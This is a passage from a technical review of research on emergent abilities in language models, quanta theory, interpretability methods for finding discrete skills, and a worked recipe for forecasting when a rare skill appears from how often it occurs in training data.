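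Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher listed there appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first, so a tiny change in probability can turn a zero into a one. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

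### Replies to the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

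For someone who needs a completely correct answer, the steep curve still describes the change that matters, even if the model's token probabilities change smoothly. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from the model.

A stronger reply is that averaging can hide abrupt drops. Multitask parity has one-bit answers and a continuous loss, so the scoring can't cause the abrupt drop in each task's loss. Yet the mean loss over tasks is smooth. A benchmark curve under a continuous metric should therefore be smooth whether or not skills are discrete. A better test uses a continuous metric on a narrow ability and compares many separate training runs.

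In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each model size, differing only in their seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Depending on the seed, performance on the same task could jump suddenly or climb steadily with model size.

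To rule out an effect of the scoring method, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. The runs still fell into two groups. One bad token can still determine the score for an answer, as in exact matching, but this measure has no threshold that could split similar runs into two groups.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the language experiments reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and continued training. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, and each mixture was used for 80 runs. When 5% of the text was exam questions, nearly all of the smaller model's runs scored close to zero on the exam. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and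 the others scored 25% or above. Beyond 20%, every run scored around chance level or better. The larger model's runs did not split at 10%.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution, so this jump remains under a continuous metric. But the skill is modest, because the failing runs did not answer in the multiple-choice format at all and the others had mainly learned to do so. The runs also started from models that had already learned most of their language, which makes them less independent than full training runs would be.

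### The missing control, on Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* follows, through training, ten seeds per model size from the family that Michaud and colleagues studied. It covers only models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token, such as continuing a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once.

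The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between two consecutive saved snapshots, which were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. All ten runs learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

To find out what had changed, the researchers took the model just before a jump and gave 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns they had just after it. This recovered most of the gain. The jump therefore coincides with a change in which tokens certain heads attend to.

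These results complicate the control that Michaud and colleagues proposed, which checks whether the mean loss over seeds falls smoothly. If ten runs each drop by 8 bits at different times, their mean falls in ten steps of 0.8 bits, which looks smooth although every run jumped. The spread between runs is more informative than their mean.

Probability is a continuous metric, but it can still make a gradual change look abrupt. If the loss fell steadily from 10 bits to 0 over ten snapshots, the probability of the right token would be only 6% after the first six and would climb to 100% over the last four. A jump within one snapshot interval is harder to explain this way, but a plot of the loss would be better evidence than plots of probability. The tasks were also chosen to have one definite answer, so they show that sharp transitions occur in language models, but not how much of the loss comes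 from them.

### A jump that the loss does not show

A claim about a much smaller model illustrates how hard it is to avoid the scoring problem. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They used five seeds, generated 30,000 characters at each snapshot, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

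The training and validation losses fell smoothly, but around steps 230 to 250 the average length of correct words began to rise steeply, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each window of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and moved the other way for incorrect words. Hong and Hong argue that these changes can't be an artefact of scoring, because several continuous measures changed together.

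But all the measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word is correct only if every character is right. This is the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. It also favours short words while the model is weak. If a share c of the words is correct, and words are correct independently of one another, the variance divided by the mean is 1 − c for the number of correct words and c for the number of incorrect ones. When c rises from 20% to 90%, the first ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A gradual rise in the share of correct words would therefore move the two ratios in opposite directions, as Hong and Hong observed.

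This calculation does not account for the brief reversal that the paper reports in the ratio for correct words. The paper's timing is also inconsistent, since it places the transition at steps 230 to 250 but describes step 300 as approaching it. The jump has not been shown to persist under a continuous metric, because the loss, the only such metric that does not depend on the word classification, does not jump.

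### Splitting the loss inside a token

If most tokens are polygenic, even a single token's loss curve mixes several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which training moves the parameters.

Between two snapshots, the parameters move some distance along each of many perpendicular directions. The change in a token's loss is approximately a sum with one term per direction, where each term is the slope of the loss along that direction times the distance moved. The method also includes a small correction for curvature. Adding up one direction's terms over training gives a curve of how much that direction contributed to the change in the token's loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the average loss has the greatest curvature, reasoning that these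 matter most for what the model learns. They then grouped tokens whose curves along a direction had similar shapes.

They first applied this to a transformer with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. The task has two known kinds of skill, handling each digit position and carrying a one from the previous column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, but not the carries. In the table, a breakthrough is "hidden" if it occurs, on average over the group, after step 1,000, when the mean loss has flattened.

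| How the loss was split | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not split, one curve per token | 51% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| By directions of sharpest curvature | 97% | 35.5% |

The second model had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss on average, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model was predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups' curves along their directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Groups based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

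These measurements don't use a pass mark, so the metric objection doesn't apply to them. But the percentages in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point, even if the bend is gentle. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups that change late, whether or not they change suddenly. Their plotted curves do show sudden changes, but only for selected directions.

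Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their directions and grouping settings by what worked best on the addition task, so the good separation of carries there is partly a result of tuning. They note that a single direction in parameter space could mix many concepts, so it need not correspond to one skill. A sudden fall along one direction can also coincide with slower changes along others, so that the token's loss never falls suddenly. The method needs frequent snapshots and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and they have applied it only to these two small models.

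## Can the separate skills be found inside a trained language model?

Researchers have divided trained models into recognisable parts and behaviours, but nobody has shown that these are quanta, the indivisible skills that the theory assumes. Loss curves are not enough to identify quanta, because a sudden drop in loss on one token does not show what the model learned or whether it helps on other tokens. Michaud and colleagues therefore used a method they call Quanta Discovery from Gradients to look for groups of tokens that a model predicts by the same means.

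### Grouping tokens by their gradients

If a model relies on the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on both tokens should be large on that module's parameters and point in similar directions. If it relies on different modules, the gradients should barely overlap. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each predicted token.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction.
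3. Find the angle θ between every pair of gradients and convert it into the similarity 1 − θ/π. Gradients in the same direction have similarity 1, perpendicular ones 0.5 and opposite ones 0.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities. This algorithm uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the table to give each token a few coordinates, then sorts the tokens into as many groups as the researcher asks for.

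Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted with a probability above 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and they guessed that well-predicted tokens are more likely to depend on a single quantum.

With 400 clusters, many but not all showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for an identifiable reason, but in one the model was continuing a numbered sequence and the correct tokens were many different numbers. In a second run, on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the clusters included predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening phrase like "One day", and a noun the story had already mentioned.

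The method probably favours groups of samples that all have the same correct token. The gradient on a layer's output weights is the product of the activity entering those weights and an error signal from the model's output, which depends heavily on the correct token. Two samples with the same correct token therefore have partly similar gradients even if the model uses different modules for them. Michaud and colleagues excluded the gradients of the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors, but the error signal still affects the gradients of the other layers.

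They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them together. This failure matters because copying is one of the few abilities with independent evidence of a shared mechanism. Olsson and colleagues had found that models of many sizes contain attention heads that do this copying, and that these heads form abruptly during training.

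### Do the cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should reflect how often each one is used in text. The Pythia models' loss exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequency of quantum k falls as k^(−1.083), so a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. Because the theory does not specify the number of clusters, Michaud and colleagues tried many, drew the envelope of the resulting curves, and measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

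The uncertainty is large enough to make this a weak test. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the Pythia exponent and the value of about 0.34 from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, four times the Pythia value. Word frequencies in ordinary text also fall with a slope near −1. Since most clusters contain a single predicted token, their sizes could follow roughly the same law even if the clusters had nothing to do with skills.

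The sample is also small for studying quanta at these ranks. With an exponent of 1.083 and infinitely many quanta, 10,000 random tokens would include on average about five that use the 100th quantum and fewer than one that uses the 1,000th. Choosing only well-predicted tokens raises these numbers, because it removes tokens that need quanta the model lacks. But if the model had learned 1,000 quanta, the sample would still include only about twelve tokens that use the 100th and one that uses the 1,000th.

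Michaud and colleagues tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the answer. They trained a network on 500 tasks with α = 0.4 and clustered 10,000 examples that it had mastered. Gradients from the same task were more similar on average than gradients from different tasks. However, the estimated slope was about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, even though each example in this data uses only one skill.

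They also built a toy model of the clustering, in which random vectors scattered around a common centre represent the gradients of each subtask. With 1,000 dimensions and a lot of noise, the toy model reproduced the sag and the sharp drop in the language model's curves. The slope of its envelope tracked the true exponent with an error of around 0.2. The subtasks have power-law sizes by design, so the toy model shows that noise can distort a real power law into the observed shape, but not what the method would produce from data without discrete subtasks.

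Another problem is that clustering puts each token into exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption of one quantum per token "likely unrealistic", and the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. A later method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, avoids this assumption. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it reconstructs each example's gradient from directions in parameter space that are active on only some examples, so several directions can be active on one token.

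### Recovering quanta from a training run

Minniti and colleagues use the training history as well as the finished network. They define a quantum as a reusable computation that a network acquires in one coordinated change, and that each input either requires or does not. When the network acquires it depends on its demand p, which corresponds to the skill frequency p_k, and its conditional complexity κ, which is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. Learning to compute x^8, for example, is much easier for a network that can already square a number. They derive an acquisition time proportional to κ/p, which reduces to the familiar 1/p_k when all skills are equally hard.

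They tested this on parity tasks arranged in trees, where the answer to a "child" task combines a new parity with the answer to its "parent". In a tree with 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, and each extra level of depth added about 14%. The networks never learned a child before its parent when child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, but they did so in 73 of 96 cases when child tasks were five times as frequent. The same target functions can thus produce different learning orders, and perhaps different quanta, because a network that sees a composite task often enough may learn it directly instead of building it from parts.

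To search for quanta they didn't design, Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer with 29,196 parameters on 300 numbers of up to six digits. Its task was to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each predicted word, they estimated how much the updates to each layer lowered the loss on that word during each stretch of training. The estimate is the learning rate times the overlap between the word's gradient and the gradient for the whole training set.

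They then approximated each layer's table of estimates by a sum of factors. Each factor has a list of the words it affects and a curve showing when during training it helped. They kept adding factors until the next one would explain less than 3% of the layer's variation, which gave 13 candidate quanta. Three acquired nearly all their effect in the first recorded interval, and the rest did so in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. The method does not force the curves to be abrupt, so their shape is some evidence for sudden acquisition.

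The yes-or-no lists, however, are an assumption that fits the data only partly. The 13 factors explained 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer on new examples, while the same number of unrestricted factors explained 75% to 79%. Lowering the cut-off from 3% to 1% also raised the number of candidate factors from 13 to 22.

Minniti and colleagues used the 13 candidates to build a second, smaller network called a Q-model. Each candidate has a gate that controls whether it is active and three units that write to the output, and four channels carry messages between candidates. The Q-model has 36% as many parameters as the transformer and predicted the same next word 84.7% of the time. Because errors add up over a whole number, the Q-model spelled out only 46% of the test numbers without a mistake, compared with 70% for the transformer.

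| Test on the Q-model | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates that one or two simple properties describe well (a score of at least 0.7 out of 1) | 6 of 13 |
| Writing units that such properties describe well | 23 of 39 |
| Deleting all four messages | Accuracy falls by 8.0 points |
| Replacing them with matched messages | Accuracy falls by 2.5 points |

The last two tests are causal, but Minniti and colleagues ran them on the Q-model rather than on the transformer. The tests show that the Q-model uses its messages, not that the transformer has the same parts. The researchers say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking whether interventions on the Q-model reflect mechanisms in the source network.

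The recovered units did share one weakness with the transformer. None of them responded reliably to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues then wrote the naming procedure as a program with 20 subroutines, trained a Q-model with that structure, and used its internal messages as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% on whole numbers and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with internal zeros. A good list of subskills can therefore improve training, but this does not show that ordinary training produces such a list.

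### Dividing up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and others, 2025) proposes a more direct approach. The method splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed on any input. Each component is part of the network itself, whereas Quanta Discovery from Gradients only groups examples of the network's behaviour.

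Each component in that method is as large as the whole network, so the method is impractical for all but tiny models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead divide each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. They count a piece as important on an input to the extent that they cannot remove it without changing the network's output. They train the pieces by shrinking the unimportant ones by random amounts and penalising any change in the output. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. The paper leaves open how to group the pieces into whole mechanisms when those mechanisms are not known in advance.

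Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They also made the removal test stricter by searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They tested combinations because two pieces may cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it. Both pieces then count as important.

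Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of these for each token. That is about 2% of the pieces in use, which suggests that the model uses different parts for different predictions. But the training procedure rewards using few pieces, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. With only the important pieces, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level that the original model had passed after roughly a tenth of its training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging removals but failed badly under a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

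These pieces are probably smaller than quanta, with one skill involving many pieces. If each piece were a quantum, every token would depend on about 200 of them, and the argument that divides the loss among single skills would not apply to any token. The attention behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues examined also arise from interactions between pieces. The researchers provide a method for grouping the pieces but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable on their own. Counting how often the model uses each piece would therefore not give the frequencies of its skills.

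### Features that form a continuous family

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for units in a model's activity rather than in its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activity vector as a sum of directions, called latents, from a large collection. A penalty keeps the number of active latents small. Ideally, each latent corresponds to a feature, a property of the input that the model represents.

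*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies the quanta argument to these features. If each feature is either present or absent, one latent can represent it, and the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features. If the k-th most common feature has frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the autoencoder's loss falls as N^(−α), as in the original theory. This agrees with earlier findings that autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

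Some features vary continuously instead of being simply present or absent, such as a feature that can take any position on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on such data and found that the latents divided the circle into arcs, which were narrower with 24 latents than with four. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. Counting the 24 latents as separate features would be a mistake, because they all represent one feature.

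They assume that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If β is smaller, extra latents go mostly to refining common features instead of finding rare ones, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a thousand times as many latents find only about 126 times as many features. In one of their simulations, a single common feature of this kind took up so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. When β is smaller than α, the total loss still falls as a power law with exponent β, but mostly because the autoencoder describes features it has already found in finer detail.

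They do not settle whether real autoencoders behave this way. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres could use more than 10,000 latents for one feature. When the feature's strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They found few groups of nearly identical latents in autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and the extreme cases they examined came from latents that were never active.

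They also measured how often the latents of two Gemma autoencoders fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because they define the slope as −(α+1), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43. With a negative α, the total frequency of the features grows without limit as more are added, and the quanta argument does not give a power law. They list several reasons why latent and feature frequencies may differ, such as one latent absorbing part of another feature's role. The slopes are also much shallower than the −1.24 from gradient clusters, although the two methods should roughly agree if both had found the quanta of ordinary text.

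### What would count as finding a quantum?

The definition of a quantum suggests three tests. A quantum should help on many different examples. Removing it should worsen the predictions that need it without affecting the others. It should also recur in larger models because, under the theory, a larger model has the quanta of a smaller one and adds rarer ones.

| Search | Unit | Reuse | Removal | Recurrence |
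|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Discovery from Gradients | Group of tokens with similar gradients | Yes, but most groups share one right token | Not tested | Tested on one Pythia size |
| Minniti and colleagues | Computation with an on/off gate | Yes, within one narrow task | Tested in the Q-model only | Not tested |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Yes, on related inputs | Built into the method | Tested on one model |
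| Michaud, Gorton and McGrath | Latent in an autoencoder | Yes, but several latents may share a feature | Not tested | Not tested |

Evidence that a model reuses a skill is most convincing when the examples have different right answers. Continuing a numbered sequence is therefore better evidence than predicting "time" after "Once upon a", which could be a memorised phrase.

The effects of removing a skill are hard to interpret. Minniti and colleagues point out that several quanta may share the same parameters, so deleting weights could damage several skills even if the network learned each one separately. Removing a single quantum could also cause wide damage if it is a prerequisite, because every skill built on it should suffer too. For a fair test, researchers need to predict in advance which examples will be affected. Bushnaq and colleagues took a step in this direction by editing the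 weights of their language model by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

A quantum should also be indivisible, so a search that is allowed more units should eventually stop finding new ones. Researchers choose the number of gradient clusters themselves, and the number of factors in the number-naming transformer rose when the cut-off was lowered. In autoencoders, one feature often splits into several as the number of latents grows. The weight decomposition does better on this test, since about three quarters of its available pieces went unused. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less splitting than in methods that decompose activity, although the number of pieces in use still depends on how strongly training penalises them.

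Recurrence is the least tested of these properties and perhaps the easiest to check. Researchers could cluster the same tokens in two Pythia models of different sizes, using only tokens that both predict well. If the larger model also has the smaller one's quanta, tokens that fall into one group in the small model should mostly stay together in the large one. Two models of the same size that differ only in random seed would give a baseline for how much the groups change by chance.

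## How would one forecast a rare skill from its frequency in the training data?

Forecasting a skill may require only its frequency, not a list of all the other skills. Michaud and colleagues briefly suggest that researchers could forecast a future capability if they could estimate how often it would help prediction in the training corpus. They leave the details open, but their formulas and those of Nam and colleagues provide most of them.

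### The recipe

1. Estimate p, the share of tokens in the training text on which the target skill would improve the prediction.
2. Pick a reference skill that existing models have learned. Estimate its frequency p_ref in the same way, and find the scale at which it appeared.
3. Scale up from the reference skill to the target.

Suppose the reference skill appeared after D_ref training tokens. Those tokens contained about τ = D_ref · p_ref uses of it, and this number is the threshold. If the same threshold applies to the target, a model needs

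D = τ/p = D_ref · (p_ref/p)

tokens to learn it. Training time follows the same rule, T = T_ref · (p_ref/p), because the multilinear model's emergent time is proportional to 1/p_k.

Model size depends on the target's rank, because a model needs room for every skill that is more common than the target. Frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), so a skill's rank is proportional to p^(−1/(α+1)), and

N = N_ref · (p_ref/p)^(1/(α+1)).

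Here N is the width of the hidden layer in a two-layer network, or the number of parameters in a language model. The target appears once the model has enough of all three resources.

The formulas use only the ratio of the two frequencies, so a counting method that inflates both by the same factor does not change the forecast. Nam and colleagues similarly calibrated their parity model on a single skill.

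### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for α. A reference skill helps on one token in a million, and it appeared in a model with a billion parameters after 10^11 training tokens, which contained about 10^5 uses of it. The target skill helps on one token in a hundred million, so 10^5 uses of it require 10^13 tokens. The example uses α = 0.083, the value inferred from the Pythia models using the quanta argument.

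| | Reference skill | Target skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 10^6 | 1 in 10^8 | 1/100 |
| Training tokens | 10^11 | 10^13 | 100 |
| Steps of a million tokens | 10^5 | 10^7 | 100 |
| Parameters | 10^9 | 7 × 10^10 | 70 |
| Compute (parameters × tokens) | 10^20 | 7 × 10^23 | 7,000 |

The last row agrees with the compute-optimal law, under which training time grows with compute C as C^((α+1)/(α+2)). Training ten times as long therefore requires 10^((α+2)/(α+1)) times the compute, or about 84 times at α = 0.083. A factor of 10 comes from the longer training and a factor of 8.4 from the larger model.

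In practice, developers split compute almost evenly between model size and data. With an exactly even split, learning a skill that is ten times rarer takes 100 times the compute, because the model grows more than the skill requires.

### From compute to a date

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an 84-fold increase takes about 2.75 years. The invented target skill is a hundred times rarer than the reference skill, so it would appear about 5.5 years later.

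The same arithmetic also works in reverse, from growth to rarity. Epoch AI puts the total growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold, which by the formula would bring skills about 120 times rarer within reach. Neither Epoch AI nor the two founding papers publish these conversions, which are simple calculations from the model's formulas.

The growth rate is itself uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the invented target between 4.9 and 6.4 years away. A slowdown would matter more:

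- The time that developers spend on a training run has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and the forecast would lengthen to 7 years.
- The largest developers have also been increasing their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production once that share is large. The combined power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate the target would be 9.7 years away.

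Better training methods could shorten the wait, since they reduce the compute needed to learn a given skill. The formula leaves them out.

### How errors spread

The forecast fits in one line. Let r be the number of times more training tokens the target needs than the reference skill did, and G the yearly growth factor of compute. Then

years = ((α+2)/(α+1)) · log(r) / log(G), with r = (τ_target/τ_ref) · (p_ref/p).

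The recipe assumes that the two thresholds are equal. If the target's threshold is ten times higher, the skill arrives 2.75 years later than forecast, or 2.75 years earlier if it is ten times lower. A tenfold error in one of the frequencies has the same effect. Because the formula contains the logarithm of r, an error of a factor of two shifts the forecast by only about ten months. But errors in frequency and threshold multiply. If each is off by a factor of three and both shift the forecast in the same direction, it is off by about 2.6 years.

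*Difficulty.* Thresholds should differ between skills because some are harder to find than others. In theory, adding one hidden position to a parity task on 32 bits makes the search take 32 times as much computation, which would mean a delay of about 4.1 years here. The reference skill should therefore be about as hard as the target, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the difficulty of a skill that no model has learned.

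The threshold can also fall as a model improves at other things. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained models without the correct answers for one skill, restored those answers at various points in training, and measured how many more tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of competence. Compared with a model starting from scratch, a model whose loss had already reached the level that the paper associates with acquiring the skill needed 30% as many tokens in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES, a text notation for molecules.

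If a rare skill's threshold were lower than the reference skill's by these factors, the forecast would be 1.2 to 1.7 years too late. The real correction is probably smaller, because a model that learns the reference skill has usually learned other things first too. A distance calculated from the model's raw outputs predicted the additional training it needed better than its score on the skill did, so a low test score may be a poor guide to how much training remains.

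Rarity could also push the threshold up, if networks treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise, as Nam and colleagues suspect.

A single reference skill cannot show whether learning time is proportional to 1/p. In the 500-task parity experiment it was proportional to p^(−0.81), and with that exponent a skill 100 times rarer takes 42 times as many steps instead of 100. The target skill in the invented example would then be learned after 5 years instead of 5.5. Forecasters could measure the exponent by calibrating on several skills of different frequencies, which would also show how much individual skills scatter around the fitted line.

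Once the forecaster has both frequencies, α matters little, because it affects only the model size. A skill ten times rarer needs 100 times the compute when α is close to 0 and 32 times when α is 1, which changes the forecast date by about eight months. α matters more if the forecaster knows only the target's rank and has to infer its frequency. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their frequency exponent at 0.2 or more. Extrapolating from rank 1,000 to rank 1,000,000 with an exponent that is off by 0.2 makes the frequency wrong by a factor of four, which moves the date by about 1.7 years.

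*Prerequisites.* Suppose the invented target depends on another skill, which the model can learn only from examples where that skill is useful by itself, and these examples make up one token in a billion. The model then needs 10^14 tokens to learn the prerequisite, so it learns the target 2.75 years later than forecast. If the target examples it saw before learning the prerequisite taught it nothing, it needs another 10^13 tokens, which adds only about six weeks.

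Composite skills need suitable reference skills for the same reason. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that simple tasks alone predict a composite task's learning curve poorly. Predictors that included other composites explained 67% to 84% of the variation, with an average error of 0.07 to 0.20 in accuracy, which suggests calibrating composite skills on other composites. But the reference curves came from the same training run as the target's, so this result does not test a forecast for larger models.

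The forecaster should judge the reference skill and the target skill by the same standard. In the multilinear model, a skill that starts at a millionth of its final strength takes 1.54 times as long to reach 95% strength as to reach 5%. If the forecaster calibrates on the first signs of the reference skill but forecasts dependable use of the target, the estimate will be about half a year too early. The error is larger in real networks, whose skills take longer to finish developing.

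The table applies one change at a time to the invented target. Compute is relative to the model in which the reference skill appeared.

| Assumption changed | Compute needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000× | 5.5 |
| Target half as frequent | 27,000× | 6.3 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 590,000× | 8.3 |
| Threshold ten times lower | 84× | 2.8 |
| Threshold at 24% to 38% of the reference skill's | 450× to 1,100× | 3.8 to 4.3 |
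| Learning time proportional to p^(−0.81) | 2,900× | 5.0 |
| α = 0.34 instead of 0.083 | 3,100× | 5.0 |
| Compute growing 2.5 times a year | 7,000× | 9.7 |

The forecast is most sensitive to the threshold and the growth of compute. We cannot get either number from the model, and the model's own parameter α has one of the smallest effects.

### What counts as a use of a skill?

In multitask sparse parity, control bits label every example with the skill it needs, so one can count each skill's frequency exactly, but ordinary text has no such labels. Michaud and colleagues give "2534 + 7261 = " as an example of text that a model can continue only by doing arithmetic. The total at the bottom of an invoice also requires addition, unless the same total appears higher up and the model can copy it. An essay on the history of arithmetic may mention addition many times without containing any sums. The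 number of documents about a topic can therefore differ greatly from the number of tokens on which the corresponding skill helps.

Whether a skill helps also depends on what else the model can do. If a model has already memorised the most common sums, learning to add won't improve its predictions on them, so the skill has a lower frequency for that model. The frequency p therefore depends on both the text and the model, and it can change during training.

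The benefit per use matters too. One skill might save 0.01 bits on each of a million tokens and another a full bit on each of 10,000 tokens. Both save 10,000 bits in total, but the formulas cannot rank them because they assume that every use is worth the same. Most tokens in language also seem to depend on several skills, so it is unclear how to divide the credit for a good prediction.

The forecaster also has to find the tokens on which a missing skill would help. A simple program can do this for addition. For a skill such as planning an experiment, the forecaster would need people with that skill or a model that already has it, and if such a model exists, the forecast is too late.

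The search is even harder for rare skills. A sample of 10^10 tokens contains only about 100 uses of a skill that helps on one token in a hundred million. That is enough to estimate the skill's frequency to within about 10% if the search makes no mistakes. But an automatic classifier that wrongly flags one token in a million would produce 100 false hits for each real one, making the hypothetical target skill look about as common as the reference skill actually is.

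Researchers have therefore used substitutes that are easier to count. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models learn to recognise a criterion from its name alone sooner when the words in that name are more frequent. The paper acknowledges that such counts mix common English words with real exposure to the concept. For example, counting the words in the criterion "Concise wording and clarity" also picks up sentences about the clarity of water. The counts came from Dolma, an open text collection, because outsiders cannot search the tested models' training data.

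Facts are easier to count, but researchers still disagree about how to count them. *LMEnt* (2025) lists earlier studies that counted documents, pairs of terms occurring together, or exact word sequences. It instead counts mentions of the entity itself, and claims that this is more accurate than matching strings. Its one-billion-parameter model recalled frequent facts better than rare ones, in line with the earlier studies.

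The closest thing to a test of the recipe in language models also concerns facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how strongly the counts of single tokens, pairs and triples in the training text favoured the right answer to a question. It used only these counts to predict when Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would learn each fact. A fact counted as learned at the first snapshot after which the right answer stayed ahead by a fixed margin. The predictions were more accurate than guessing the same learning time for all facts.

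That guess was a fairly strong competitor, because its error was only about one doubling of training time for two of the three models. In the two smaller models, single-token counts mattered less as training went on, and counts of pairs and triples mattered most by the end. Even for simple facts, no single frequency in the text determined when the models learned them.

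## How far can the arrival of rare, safety-relevant capabilities be forecast in practice?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of a dangerous capability based on how often the skill appears in training data. Evidence on whether such a forecast would work comes from experiments that vary how often something appears in that data. Developers and governments also make other kinds of forecasts, which show what can be predicted without knowing any frequencies.

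### Does more frequent mean earlier?

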